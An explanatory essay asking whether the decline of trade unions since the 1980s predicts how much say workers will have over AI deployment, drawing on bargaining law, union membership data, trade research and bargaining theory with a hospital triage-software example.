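# Does the decline of unions since the 1980s predict how much say workers will have over AI?

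## The prediction and what it assumes

Trade unions, which negotiate with employers over pay and working conditions on workers' behalf, have lost members and bargaining strength in most rich countries since about 1980. Over the same decades, companies moved production abroad, bought more from foreign suppliers and put robots into factories. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing share of office, technical and service work, and some observers expect a similar loss of bargaining strength. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, asked what would happen to most people if AI hit office staff as hard as globalisation had hit factory workers.

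Fink was speaking mainly about who collects the gains, but a narrower worry is about who controls how AI is used. Someone at every employer decides whether to use an AI system, where, and within what limits. Some of these deployment decisions are safety-relevant, meaning they change the risk of harm to workers, users or the public. If unions declined because employers found a substitute for their members, then AI, as a further substitute, might take away whatever say workers still have over such decisions. The strength of that inference depends on what "decline" and "say" mean, because union membership, contracts, power and influence do not always change together.

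### How a collective agreement works

Unions work mainly through collective agreements, contracts that set pay, hours and other conditions for a whole group of employees. In the United States, the employees of a workplace, or of one part of it, first choose a union to represent them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that polices the bargaining that follows, sets out the rules in *Collective bargaining rights*. The two sides must bargain in good faith until they agree or reach an impasse. At an impasse, the employer may impose terms it has already offered. Until then, with a few exceptions, it may not change pay or conditions on its own. Neither side has to make concessions, but the damage each can do pushes them towards a deal. The union can call a strike, and the employer can lock its workers out or hire permanent replacements for strikers. Ray explains in *Doing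 Well by Being Good* that a signed contract binds everyone in the group, union member or not.

Workers enforce a union contract through a complaints procedure inside the firm. If a hospital's contract promises nurses two weeks' notice of a shift change and a manager gives two days, a nurse can file a grievance. The union and management try to settle it, and if they fail, an outside arbitrator decides. The economists Freeman and Medoff reported in *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979) that 99 percent of major American union contracts provided for grievances and 95 percent for arbitration, while relatively few non-union firms had anything comparable.

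In much of Europe, the main bargaining covers an entire industry. Unions and an employers' association negotiate one agreement, which individual companies then apply or improve on.

### Density, coverage, bargaining power and voice

Most talk of union decline is about union density, the share of employees who are union members. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, density fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in the latest data, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are union members. The two figures tend to stay close where bargaining happens company by company, but they can be very far apart where it happens by industry.

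France is the standard example of low union membership alongside high coverage by collective agreements. *Mythes et réalités de la syndicalisation en France* (2004), from Dares, the French labour ministry's research office, put union membership in private firms at 5.2% of employees. Collective agreements covered 97.7% of private-sector employees that year, according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for France*. The gap comes from a legal procedure called extension. After unions and employers in an industry sign an agreement, they ask the labour ministry to extend it, and the ministry nearly always issues an order that applies the terms to every employer and employee in that industry.

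None of this makes French unions strong negotiators. Eurofound notes that in 2022 the minimum rates that unions and employers had agreed in more than 39 industries were below the legal minimum wage, so they did nothing to raise the pay of the worst-paid workers in those industries. The OECD warns more generally that high coverage can hide weak unions, or expired agreements whose terms remain formally valid. Unions also need bargaining power, the ability of one side to get terms closer to what it wants. It depends largely on what each side can do without the other. *Losing Leverage*, a law review essay by Estlund (2023) on how easily employers can replace their staff, compares how much a worker's departure would hurt the employer with how much it would hurt the worker. On both counts, an intensive-care nurse in a city with six hospitals is in a stronger position than a hospital porter in a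 town with one employer. No official statistic records any of this, which is one reason why density is so often used instead.

Worker voice is any arrangement through which workers influence an employer's decisions. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished between leaving a disappointing organisation (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* points out that his theory dealt with consumers; Freeman and Medoff applied it to the workplace. They argued that unions act both as monopolies, raising members' wages above the market level at some cost to everyone else, and as a collective voice for workers. In their account, voice at work has to be collective because lighting, safety and the speed of a production line affect everyone, so each worker is tempted to let somebody else complain, and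 because an employer can dismiss the one who does. Without a union, firms respond mainly to the workers most likely to quit, typically the younger and more mobile ones, and only as long as they want to keep those workers.

### How much say: the case of a triage system

Workers can have more or less say over a decision. Suppose a hospital plans to buy an AI triage system, software that reads the vital signs and notes of patients arriving in the emergency department and ranks how urgently each one needs care. The purchase affects safety because such software can prompt treatment, and a wrong ranking can leave a very sick person in the waiting room. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse saw it and told a colleague to room the patient at once and start intravenous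 fluids.

The hospital gives its nurses the least say when it only tells them what the system does and when it goes live. They can prepare, complain or resign, but nobody has to answer them. If the hospital consults them, it must also hear their views, but it can still decide as it likes. Pat Kane, who runs the New York State Nurses Association, reports that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital have won a contract under which they review AI technology before their hospital introduces it. Whether such a review is more than consultation depends on what happens when the nurses object.

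The next step up is negotiation, which American law divides into two kinds. Under effects bargaining, the hospital alone decides whether to buy the system but has to negotiate the consequences for staff, such as training, the number of nurses on a shift, or whether managers may discipline a nurse who overrides the ranking. Under decision bargaining, the hospital has to negotiate the purchase itself. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, employers may be free to make some operational changes, such as subcontracting and relocation, without bargaining over the decision, but they must still bargain over its effects.

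Decision bargaining can set limits on how a system is used, which can matter as much as whether the employer buys it. National Nurses United, a union, describes nurses who demanded to bargain over who judges how much care a patient needs. They were preparing to picket the hospital when management issued a memo leaving the final decision on nursing hours to a registered nurse. A similar clause in the triage case would make the software's ranking advisory.

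The veto is at the top of the scale. In Germany, the employees of a workplace can elect a works council, a body with legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021), a law firm's briefing, explains that councils have a right of co-determination, or joint decision, over software that allows conclusions about employees' behaviour or performance. If the triage system logged how fast each nurse responded to an alert, a hospital under this law could not decide alone to switch it on. But because this right concerns the monitoring of staff, it would not apply to a system that ranked patients badly and recorded nothing about the nurses. According to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a German AI project may require information, consultation or full co-determination, depending on what the system does and what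 the employer wants it for.

All of this also depends on when workers get involved. For *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) sat in on talks between the American health provider Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions. They found that the sharpest disagreement was over what "early involvement" meant. The unions wanted to take part from the moment anyone defined a problem that AI might solve. Managers doubted this was feasible, because of confidentiality and because so many parts of the organisation make technology decisions. Nurses with a formal right to negotiate over a triage system may have little left to negotiate if they first hear of it after the hospital has signed with the vendor.

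### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the prediction can take a form that evidence could support or damage:

1. Open trade gave employers an alternative to unionised domestic labour.
2. This weakened unions.
3. AI gives employers a comparable alternative.
4. Workers with less bargaining power have less say over deployment.
5. Therefore that say will erode.

Estlund comes closest to a scholarly version of the prediction. She treats offshoring, domestic outsourcing and automation as ways for a firm to replace its employees, and argues that together they help explain why workers have lost power. On her account, a firm can gain power from these options without using them. For example, a hospital that could realistically hand triage to software gains leverage over its triage nurses as soon as they know it, even if it never buys the software. She offers this as a hypothesis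 and says that, as a legal scholar, she lacks the tools to test it. Her subject is also power in the labour market at large, so premise 4, which moves from that power to a say over AI systems, needs separate support.

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank sympathetic to unions, offers a serious alternative to the first two premises. It holds that institutional changes, not technology, undercut workers' leverage in recent decades. It counts the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and a shift in macroeconomic priorities among those changes. If trade wasn't the cause either, the defeat described in premise 2 as economic was political.

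Premise 3 depends mostly on the word "comparable". A garment firm that opened a plant overseas could close the one at home. If a hospital buys triage software but still needs as many nurses to act on its rankings, its nurses are no easier to do without. But AI may also affect workers whom trade did not, since no hospital could send its emergency department abroad. Marty Manley, a former union organiser writing for American Compass, quotes the head of a leading AI company as warning that job losses will strip ordinary people of "their economic leverage", but he also notes how often experts have overstated such effects.

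Premise 4 sounds like common sense, and the industrial relations scholar David Lewin criticizes Freeman and Medoff for emphasizing voice while neglecting the power that gets workers heard. But the German works council doesn't fit the premise easily, because its right of consent comes from a statute that stays in force even if nurses become easier to replace. Kochan and colleagues conclude from Kaiser that effective voice requires both formal structures and leverage. Perhaps the most important open question in the argument is how far formal structures can preserve workers' voice after their leverage is gone.

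Only premises 1 and 2 rely on history. Someone could accept premises 3 and 4 on theoretical grounds and reach the conclusion without mentioning the 1980s. The history provides evidence for a general rule that workers lose power when employers gain a substitute for them. If unions declined for other reasons, workers might still lose their say over AI, but the decline of unions would not have predicted it. The conclusion also assumes that nothing strongly offsets this loss of power, such as a new law or a lasting shortage of nurses.

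### Three meanings of "predicts"

Taken most literally, the prediction is that workers' say over AI should shrink by about half, because union density halved in about forty years. For that to hold, AI would have to replace a similar share of work at a similar pace, under similar laws, and workers' say would have to follow union density closely. Wide differences in union decline between countries equally open to trade would count heavily against the prediction, because there would be no single rate of decline to apply to AI. The political scientist Munger gives a more general reason for doubt in *Knowledge Decays*, which is that even a well-run causal study yields an estimate for a given time, place and population.

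A more modest claim is that workers' say will fall by some unknown amount. Studies would support this if they found that trade, offshoring and robots all weakened workers, in different countries and on different measures, especially if some measured influence over decisions and not just wages or membership. Cases in which employers gained a substitute for workers, but workers kept or increased their say, would count against it. A few scattered exceptions would barely weaken the claim. If the exceptions clustered, for instance in countries with industry-wide bargaining, the direction would depend on institutions, and anyone making a forecast for AI would have to specify which institutions they were assuming.

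The third possibility is that the same mechanism operates under specific conditions. Workers lose say when their employer can credibly do without them and no law or contract independently secures their say. This could be true even if worker voice as a whole were growing. If it is true, workers whose jobs could move abroad or be automated should have lost more influence during the decline than workers whose jobs could not, and losses should have been smaller where the law guaranteed a voice. In the hospital, billing clerks would lose influence before emergency nurses did. If workers whom no employer could replace lost just as much, the cause was probably law or politics instead. If easily replaced workers with no legal protection kept their influence, the mechanism itself would be in doubt.

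## The long-run record of unions and nonstandard work

The share of American workers in unions began to fall in the mid-1950s, about 25 years before the decline is usually said to have started. The peak rate depends on which group union members are measured against. Troy (1965), in *Trade Union Membership, 1897–1962*, put it at 26% of the labour force in 1953. Mayer (2004), in *Union Membership Trends in the United States*, counted 28.3% of employed workers in 1954, while the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* gives 33.5% for the same year. For private firms alone, the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019* shows a peak of 35.7% in 1953. These estimates differ by up to ten points, but all the peaks fall in 1953 or 1954, when American manufacturers had few serious foreign rivals.

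Comparable official figures start in 1983. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) puts union density at 20.1% in 1983 and 10.0% in 2025. Because the workforce grew, density fell more steeply than the number of members, which went from 17.7 million to 14.7 million. The 2025 figures lack data for October because a government shutdown prevented that month's survey.

Private firms account for the whole loss in union membership. According to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, they had just under 12 million union members in 1983 and 7.4 million in 2025, while membership among government employees rose from 5.7 million to 7.3 million. Union members now make up 5.9% of workers in private firms and 32.9% in government. This gap is consistent with unions surviving where workers are hard to replace, since a city can't move its police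 force abroad. But it could also exist because a city has no competitor with lower wages and has less reason than a private firm to fight a union.

Union density fell most steeply among men. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) cites private-sector figures showing a drop from 34% to 8% among men between 1973 and 2007, and from 16% to 6% among women. A slightly different series, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Data on the erosion of union membership*, puts private-sector density among men at 34% in 1979, 17% in 1993 and 10% in 2013. About 70% of that loss had happened by 1993, well before the surge in Chinese imports around 2000, so those imports cannot have started the decline. Trade in general is harder to rule out, since American steel and car makers were already losing sales to Japanese and European firms in the 1970s.

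Unions also scaled back their recruiting. To gain members at a new workplace, an American union normally has to win an election there. Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar (2021), in *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing*, count just over 6,800 such elections in 1964 and just over 1,600 in 2008. The number fell almost as fast outside manufacturing as inside it, which seems hard to explain by foreign competition. However, they argue that the decline accelerated further after 2000 and that Chinese imports explain nearly all of that acceleration.

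### The air traffic controllers' strike

The number of union representation elections rose during the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and then fell sharply, from about 8,000 in 1980 to 4,400 in 1990, according to *Ronald Reagan and the Politics of Declining Union Organization* (Farber and Western, 2002). The usual explanation is political. In August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, whose union was called PATCO, and barred the government from ever rehiring them, according to the Pew Research Center. *Is the PATCO Era Ending?* (History News Network, 2021) calls this a turning point. In its account, large companies began to provoke strikes so that they could replace the strikers, and by the late 1980s unions had almost stopped striking. The government's count of stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers also fell, from 187 in 1980 to 5 in 2009.

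The downturn in union elections, however, began before Reagan fired the controllers. Farber and Western fitted three connected straight lines to the monthly number of elections from 1974 to 1999, choosing the months of the two bends to get the closest fit. The first bend came in May 1981, three months before the firings, and they put the probability that it came after them at less than 0.1%. In manufacturing, the downturn began in late 1979, before Reagan was elected. His appointees didn't gain a majority on the National Labor Relations Board until 1983, when elections had already fallen by about half. Charles and colleagues cite this study as attributing the decline to the political climate after the strike, but its findings are evidence against that explanation.

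A recession doesn't explain the collapse either. Unemployment jumped in the first half of 1980 and then levelled off, while union elections fell most sharply in the first half of 1981. Farber and Western admit they have no good explanation. They suggest that Reagan's election may itself have discouraged organising, but say there is no way to test this.

Employers were resisting unions well before Reagan. Farber and Western report that charges of illegal conduct against employers rose sixfold between 1945 and 1980. The share of union election victories that led to a first contract also fell, from 86% in 1955 to 63% in 1980. Reagan's appointees then gave employers more freedom to question union supporters and to make misleading statements during organizing campaigns.

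Unions kept winning about half of their elections throughout the 1980s, but employer resistance can reduce the number of elections without lowering the share that unions win. In Farber and Western's model, a union contests an election only if the probability of winning, multiplied by the value of a win, exceeds the cost of the campaign. Suppose a win is worth $100,000 to the union and a campaign costs $30,000. The union will then try any workplace where its chances are better than 30%. If employer resistance raises the cost to $50,000, the union gives up on workplaces where its chances are between 30% and 50%. It holds fewer elections, but its success rate doesn't fall, because it abandoned the elections it was most likely to lose.

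### Jobs grew where unions were absent

The missing elections explain only a small part of the fall in union density. After adjusting for survey errors, Farber and Western estimate that private-sector density fell from 18.4% in 1981 to 7.4% in 1998. They estimate that it would still have fallen to 9.7% if unions had kept organising at their earlier pace, so weaker organising accounts for only about a fifth of the decline.

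Most of the rest came from differences in job growth. From 1973, non-union employment in the private sector grew by 2.8% a year, while union employment shrank at about the same rate. At those rates, an economy that started with 100 union workers and 300 others would have about 75 union workers and 395 others after ten years, and union density would fall from 25% to 16%. Farber and Western conclude that unions would have had to recruit perhaps 10 or 20 times as many people to make a real difference.

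Part of this is a composition effect. Union density falls when jobs move from unionised industries to less unionised ones, even if density within each industry stays the same and no employer breaks a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 17.8% of workers in utilities belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 1.3% in professional and technical services and 0.8% in finance.

But this accounting doesn't explain why the unionised jobs disappeared. Imports may have closed factories, or machines may have taken over the work. Owners may also have built new factories in southern states because unions were weak there, in which case employer opposition appears in the statistics as job growth. Technology is a serious candidate. Agnolin and colleagues describe how, from the 1980s onwards, computers eliminated many decently paid clerical and factory jobs, and many of the people who lost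 them moved into low-paid services. They find that industrial robots later lowered union density similarly, by moving employment towards less unionised industries. If machines eliminated more unionised jobs than imports did, the first premise of the prediction is wrong, but its conclusion about AI might be better supported, because computers are a closer precedent for AI than trade is.

Kollmeyer (2021), in *Post-industrial capitalism and trade union decline in affluent democracies*, estimated how much three workforce changes affected union density in 18 rich countries between 1960 and 2015: the decline of industrial jobs, the growth of the foreign-born population and women's rising share of employment. He predicted density with all three at their 1960 levels and again with all three at their 2015 levels. The predictions differed by 12.8 percentage points when he assumed that each change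 had a separate effect, and by 9.0 points when he assumed that the changes could strengthen or weaken one another's effects.

In the simpler model, immigration and women's employment account for nearly all of this estimate of 9 to 13 points. The loss of industrial jobs had almost no effect of its own, so the estimate should not be read as the effect of the shift to services. Kollmeyer argues that solidarity is harder in a more diverse workforce, and that unions have often neglected migrants and women, who are more likely to hold marginal jobs. In the United States, though, the gap between the sexes has almost closed. In 1983, 24.7% of men and 14.6% of women were union members, and by 2025 the figures were 10.4% and 9.6%. Women's share of employment rose over the same decades as many other changes that hurt unions, so some of the effect attributed to women's employment may come from those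 changes.

### Countries where unions held on

Other rich countries also lost union members, but at very different rates. Most of the fall in average OECD union density since 1985 had happened by 2005, when density was 19%. Bargaining coverage has fallen less steeply than density since 1985, from 47% to 33.6%, and Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer point out that collective agreements still cover a large share of formal workers around the world. Union density rose in Iceland, where it is now 90%, and stayed fairly stable in Canada, Korea and Norway. Canada and Norway trade far more than the United States relative to the size of their economies, so exposure to trade alone can't determine how fast unions shrink. This evidence is enough to reject the most literal version of the prediction, that workers' say over AI will halve.

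The countries where about half of employees or more belong to a union are Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. In all but Norway, union-linked funds help run unemployment insurance, an arrangement called the Ghent system after the Belgian city. Someone who joins a union for the insurance has a reason to stay even if the union wins little in bargaining, so both high and falling density can mislead. High membership may partly reflect demand for insurance, and when private funds began to offer cover without union membership, density fell for a reason unrelated to employers finding substitutes for workers.

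Collective bargaining coverage tracked bargaining rules more closely than union membership. It fell furthest in Central and Eastern Europe, after the end of central planning. It also fell steeply in Britain, New Zealand and Australia, where governments curbed industry-wide bargaining. Where unions still negotiate with whole groups of employers, coverage has mostly stayed high, although it can decline slowly. In the Netherlands, it fell from 76.7% in 2010 to 72.5% in 2024, according to WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025). Employers' organisations help sustain these systems, and they have barely shrunk. The OECD estimates that 55% of private-sector employees work for a member firm, compared with 59% in the 1980s.

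This is good evidence that law and institutions mattered, but trade may still have played a part. A government may pass laws that weaken unions because it fears its companies can't compete abroad. The laws would then be the immediate cause of the decline, and trade would be one of the reasons for passing them.

### Regressions on globalisation

Researchers have tried to separate these causes by following many countries over many years and testing whether unions shrank more where trade grew more. Most early studies found little effect. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Peter Lange concluded in 2002 that the effects of globalisation were "marginal and conditional on particular economic institutions". The sociologist David Brady reported in 2007 "no evidence that globalization undermines workers' likelihood of being union members". Kollmeyer notes that Brady compared countries at a single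 point in time. That can show whether people in more globalised countries are less likely to be union members, but not whether membership falls as trade grows.

Mahutga, Gao and Pandian (2025), in *Global Value Chains and Union Decline in Rich Democracies*, argue that earlier studies measured the wrong kind of trade. Most used openness, which is exports plus imports relative to the size of the economy. Openness counts a Danish company's sales of pumps to Germany the same way as a retailer's switch from domestic shirts to shirts from Bangladesh, although only the retailer has found a cheaper substitute for domestic workers. Strong unions may also encourage companies to buy abroad. Countries with strong unions would then tend to have high imports, which could hide the damage that imports do to unions.

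Mahutga and colleagues therefore measured manufactured imports from poorer countries, as a share of all imports, in 22 rich democracies from 1963 to 2017. In an ordinary regression, the growth of these imports predicted 4.6 points of the average 15.2-point fall in union density. To deal with the two-way causation, they then predicted each country's imports from what other rich countries bought from poorer countries in the same year, which the country's own unions could hardly influence. This raised the estimate to 12.3 points, about four-fifths of the decline.

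That figure is probably too high. The average for other rich countries is almost the same for every country in a given year, so it mainly tracks the passage of time. The model allows for lasting differences between countries and for a steady trend, but anything else that spread through rich countries along a similar curve, such as computers, could be counted as an effect of trade. The result is also fragile. The overall effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for employment in finance, insurance and real estate, and lost statistical significance when they measured imports relative to GDP. They attribute such differences to changes in the sample. This is plausible for the finance test, which lost nearly half the observations, but not for the GDP test, which lost six out of 1,061.

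Other results support them. Imports from rich countries, where employers save much less on wages, had no comparable effect. Imports from poorer countries also reduced density less in countries that coordinated wage bargaining nationally or had Ghent funds, which fits the conditional version of the prediction better than the simple one. Kollmeyer, using different data, also found that density fell as imports rose. It seems safer to conclude that trade with poorer countries contributed to the decline than to say how much. Adding Kollmeyer's 9 to 13 points to Mahutga and colleagues' 12.3 would give a larger decline than unions actually suffered, so the two estimates must overlap or at least one must be too large.

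National averages can also hide a real effect. Suppose imports close unionised clothing factories in one region, while hospitals in another hire unionised nurses. National density may not change, even though the clothing workers have lost their union and their bargaining power. Agnolin and colleagues argue that the causes of union decline are essentially impossible to identify without figures for regions and industries. Membership figures also don't measure the leverage that, according to Estlund, employers gain from options they never use. For example, a union may keep all its members but accept a pay freeze because management has mentioned a plant in Mexico.

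### Nonstandard employment

Union statistics also provide little information about people outside permanent, full-time jobs with one direct employer. Such nonstandard employment includes part-time and temporary jobs, agency work, independent contracting and work found through platforms such as Uber. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that 5.7% of American part-time employees belong to a union, compared with 10.9% of full-time employees. It leaves out the self-employed, which can distort the trend in union density. If a delivery company turns its non-union drivers into independent contractors, they drop out of the count of employees and measured density rises.

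Economists have struggled to establish how much nonstandard work has grown. In 2016 Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger published a survey suggesting that the share of American workers in "alternative" arrangements had risen from 10.7% in 2005 to 15.8% in 2015. They counted independent contractors, on-call workers, and people working through temporary agencies or contract firms. The government repeated its own survey in 2017 and found 10.1%. In 2019 Katz and Krueger reexamined the evidence and concluded that the true increase was probably only one or two percentage points. Their survey had been small, and the labour market was still recovering from the recession when they ran it.

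Other countries show no common trend. In Japan, the share of employees in jobs that official statistics call non-regular rose from about one in six in the mid-1980s to more than a third. In Spain, about a third of employees had temporary contracts in the mid-2000s, but the share fell to about a sixth after a 2021 reform restricted such contracts. Both countries were exposed to the same world economy, so the law seems to have considerable influence over how many workers hold these jobs.

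These workers are harder to organise for practical reasons. An American union needs signatures from at least 30% of a workplace before it can ask for an election, and where turnover is high, many of the people who signed may have left before the vote. Kollmeyer adds that service workplaces are often small and scattered, so each campaign gains few members. High turnover can also lead unions to see little benefit in recruiting such workers and to try only half-heartedly. Still, an increase of one or two percentage points in alternative work can't explain much of a decline that halved American union density.

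These counts largely miss a change that the economist David Weil described in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014). He argued that large companies, under pressure from investors to concentrate on what they did best, handed much of their other work to subcontractors, franchisees and staffing agencies, but kept control through detailed standards and close monitoring. A hotel may carry a famous brand while one company owns the building, another manages it and a third employs the cleaners. Many of those cleaners have permanent, full-time jobs, so most surveys count them as standard employees.

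Cleaners may have less say over their work when the company that employs them doesn't make the decisions. If the hotel brand introduces software that sets how many minutes a cleaner has for each room, the cleaners' union will bargain with a contractor that didn't choose the software and may have no power to change it. Union density wouldn't measure this loss of influence, because every cleaner could still be a union member.

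## What bargaining theory says about an employer who can replace workers

In principle, bargaining theory can be used to calculate the leverage that union membership figures don't measure. Its standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 worked out what deal two rational parties should reach if each knows what the other can get without a deal. A worker's or employer's outside option is what they get if the two fail to agree. The surplus is whatever they produce together beyond the sum of their outside options. They bargain only over the surplus, because neither will accept less than they could get elsewhere.

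Nash started from a few conditions, for example that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions gain equally. He proved that only one rule satisfies them, which is to choose the deal that makes the two sides' gains, multiplied together, as large as possible. Take an invented example. A worker produces output worth 100 and could earn 40 elsewhere, while the employer gets nothing if the job stays empty. At a wage of w, the worker gains w − 40 and the employer gains 100 − w. The product of the two is largest when they are equal, at a wage of 70. Economists also use a general version, in which one side may take more than half of the surplus:

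wage = worker's outside option + worker's share × (output − worker's outside option − employer's outside option)

With an equal split, that gives 40 + ½ × (100 − 40 − 0) = 70.

If an AI system could do the job and leave the employer 50 after all its costs, the outside options would add up to 90. The surplus would shrink from 60 to 10 and the wage would fall to 45, even if nobody lost a job and the employer never bought the system. This illustrates Estlund's hypothesis about unused options. If the system improved until it was worth a net 65, the outside options would add up to 105, more than the worker and employer can produce together. The employer would pay at most 35 and the worker could earn 40 elsewhere, so the system would replace the worker.

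Some game theorists doubt that the threat of replacement by AI lowers wages unless the employer would gain by carrying it out. At a wage of 70 the employer keeps 30, so it would lose money by switching to a system worth only 20. The formula still lowers the wage to 60, but the sceptics think the worker can ignore the threat and keep 70. They would agree that a system worth 50 lowers the wage, but only to 50, where the employer does as well with the worker as with the system.

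AI could also lower what the worker gets elsewhere. If other employers have the same software and the worker's outside option falls to 30, the wage drops from 45 to 40. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, measure workers' power by the cost of losing a job, which depends on that outside option. They argue that globalisation and new technology reduced workers' share of American income mainly by weakening that power.

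But the same system might make the worker more productive. If it raises their joint output to 150 and is worth only 50 without the worker, the surplus is 60 again and the wage returns to 70. The wage depends on how much more the employer earns with the worker than without, so even a very capable system can leave pay unchanged if the employer still needs someone to work with it.

### What workers would pay for a say over AI

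Workers can bargain for things other than pay. Suppose AI is already worth 50 to the employer, and the workers ask for a clause that limits where the employer may deploy it. The clause is worth 12 to them and costs the employer 8. Both sides can gain from signing it because it is worth more than it costs, but the workers have to pay for it through a wage cut from 45 to 35. Counting the value of the clause, the workers end up with 47 and the employer with 57, so each side is better off by 2.

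If the wage can't go below 45, perhaps because of a legal minimum or an industry agreement, the employer won't sign, because with the clause it would earn 47, less than the 50 it could get from AI alone. A rule that protects low-paid workers' wages can also prevent them from trading some of their pay for influence, though many couldn't afford to anyway.

Now suppose AI improves and the clause costs the employer 20. The workers would give up at most 12 for it and the employer would want at least 20, so the two sides won't agree to the clause at any wage. A say over AI deployment costs an employer whatever it could have earned by using AI without that limit, so the cost rises as AI improves. A grievance procedure or a longer lunch break costs about the same however good the software is.

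The clause may also become more valuable to workers, since better AI gives them more to lose. If it were worth 25 to them and cost the employer 20, both sides would sign, but the wage would fall from 45 to 22.5. With an equal split, the wage cut is always halfway between the clause's value to workers and its cost to the employer.

This calculation leaves out people outside the negotiation. If a limit on triage software is worth 12 to nurses and 15 to patients, and costs the hospital 20, it would be worth having, but nurses and managers bargaining for themselves would not agree to it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about competing firms. In its model, firms automate too much because each ignores the harm its automation does to other firms through the market for their products. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't correct this, because the harm falls on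 other firms.

If the law bars an employer from using AI without the workers' consent, the employer loses its outside option. It gets nothing when talks fail, and the wage returns to 70. Even then, a system worth 65 would put the job at risk, because the employer could pay the worker to leave, and any payment between 30 and 35 would make both of them better off than if the worker stayed. Workers with a veto may therefore sell it. They would be less likely to do so if they valued the limit on AI for another reason, such as their patients' safety.

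### Which workers are hard to replace

The Nash model takes the employer's outside option as given. An older theory explains why some employers have a better one than others. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), imagined a strike by plasterers and asked when they could force up their pay. He gave four conditions:

1. Builders have no good substitute for plasterers at a moderate price.
2. People who want houses will pay much more rather than go without.
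3. Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house.
4. Bricklayers and others in the trade will accept much less when building slows down, which leaves more money for plasterers.

The economist John Hicks later refined these conditions, and textbooks now present them as the Hicks-Marshall rules. They concern the elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage of jobs that disappear when wages rise by 1%. Demand is more elastic if employers can easily replace workers with other inputs, if the prices of those inputs rise little as employers buy more, if customers are sensitive to price, and usually if wages are a large share of costs. *Labor Demand Elasticities*, a textbook chapter, concludes that unions win smaller raises where demand is more elastic, because each raise eliminates more of their members' jobs.

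It illustrates this with unionised garment workers in New York. Shoppers could buy foreign clothes, and employers could hire cheaper non-union workers in the South or abroad. The union kept its wage demands moderate and campaigned for limits on imports and a higher federal minimum wage.

A formula in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) combines three of the rules. If s is the workers' share of total costs, σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can substitute other inputs, and η (eta) measures how strongly customers react to price, then:

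elasticity of labour demand = (1 − s)σ + sη

Suppose a small group of specialists accounts for 5% of an employer's costs, a 1% price increase reduces sales by 1%, and the specialists are hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. A 10% raise would then eliminate about 2.4% of their jobs. If the group accounted for half of costs, the same raise would eliminate 6%. The specialists' small share of costs therefore protects them, as it did Marshall's plasterers.

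AI could reverse that rule, leaving specialists who have relied on being a minor expense more vulnerable to job losses than the larger group. If AI raised σ from 0.2 to 3, the specialists would lose 29% of their jobs after the same 10% raise, and the larger group would lose 20%. The textbook chapter notes that this exception applies when employers can switch inputs more easily than customers can switch products.

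These numbers are illustrative, and past estimates differ greatly from them. According to the textbook, a 10% wage rise has typically reduced a firm's employment by about 10% in the long run, with roughly half of the loss due to substitution. Labor demand is also more elastic in the long run, according to the same book, because employers need time to find alternatives. Unions try to limit those alternatives through work rules, such as a minimum crew for a locomotive. A clause limiting AI is a rule of this kind. It could protect workers' future pay as well as their influence, so they may have reason to value it at more than 12.

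The rule about customers can work in workers' favour. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% as much as a person, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, even though firms dismissed nobody, because AI filled vacancies that would have gone to people. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because firms could lower their prices, sell more and hire more. The simulation doesn't measure any real labour market, but it shows why a union can't use the price of AI alone to estimate how many jobs are at risk.

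### Rodrik on open trade

The economist Dani Rodrik applied this reasoning to globalisation in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997). He argued that trade made the demand for less-skilled workers more elastic. An employer might want as many workers as before at the current wage, but if they asked for higher pay, it could now buy from abroad instead. Rodrik argued that economists had neglected this effect, as most research at the time was about whether trade reduced the demand for these workers.

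Rodrik concluded that workers who are easier to replace pay a larger share of the cost of better conditions, have less stable earnings and hours, and lose bargaining power. The first of these affects how much say workers can get. An employer with no alternative to its current workers might absorb part of the cost of a safety committee, but one that can easily go elsewhere will make the workers pay for it through lower wages. If Rodrik is right, workers could lose influence over decisions even where trade had little measurable effect on employment.

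In *Trade Openness* (1999), Panagariya replied to Rodrik that openness need not make labour demand more elastic. If the workforce grows in a small, open country that makes both clothes and machinery, the country can make more clothes and sell them at the world price, so wages need not fall. In a closed economy, the extra clothes would push down the price of clothes and probably wages too. This contrast supports Rodrik, but if trade leads the country to specialise in one product, it can no longer adjust by changing its mix of products, and demand for its workers may be less elastic than in a closed economy. Panagariya shows that all three of Rodrik's conclusions can fail in standard trade models.

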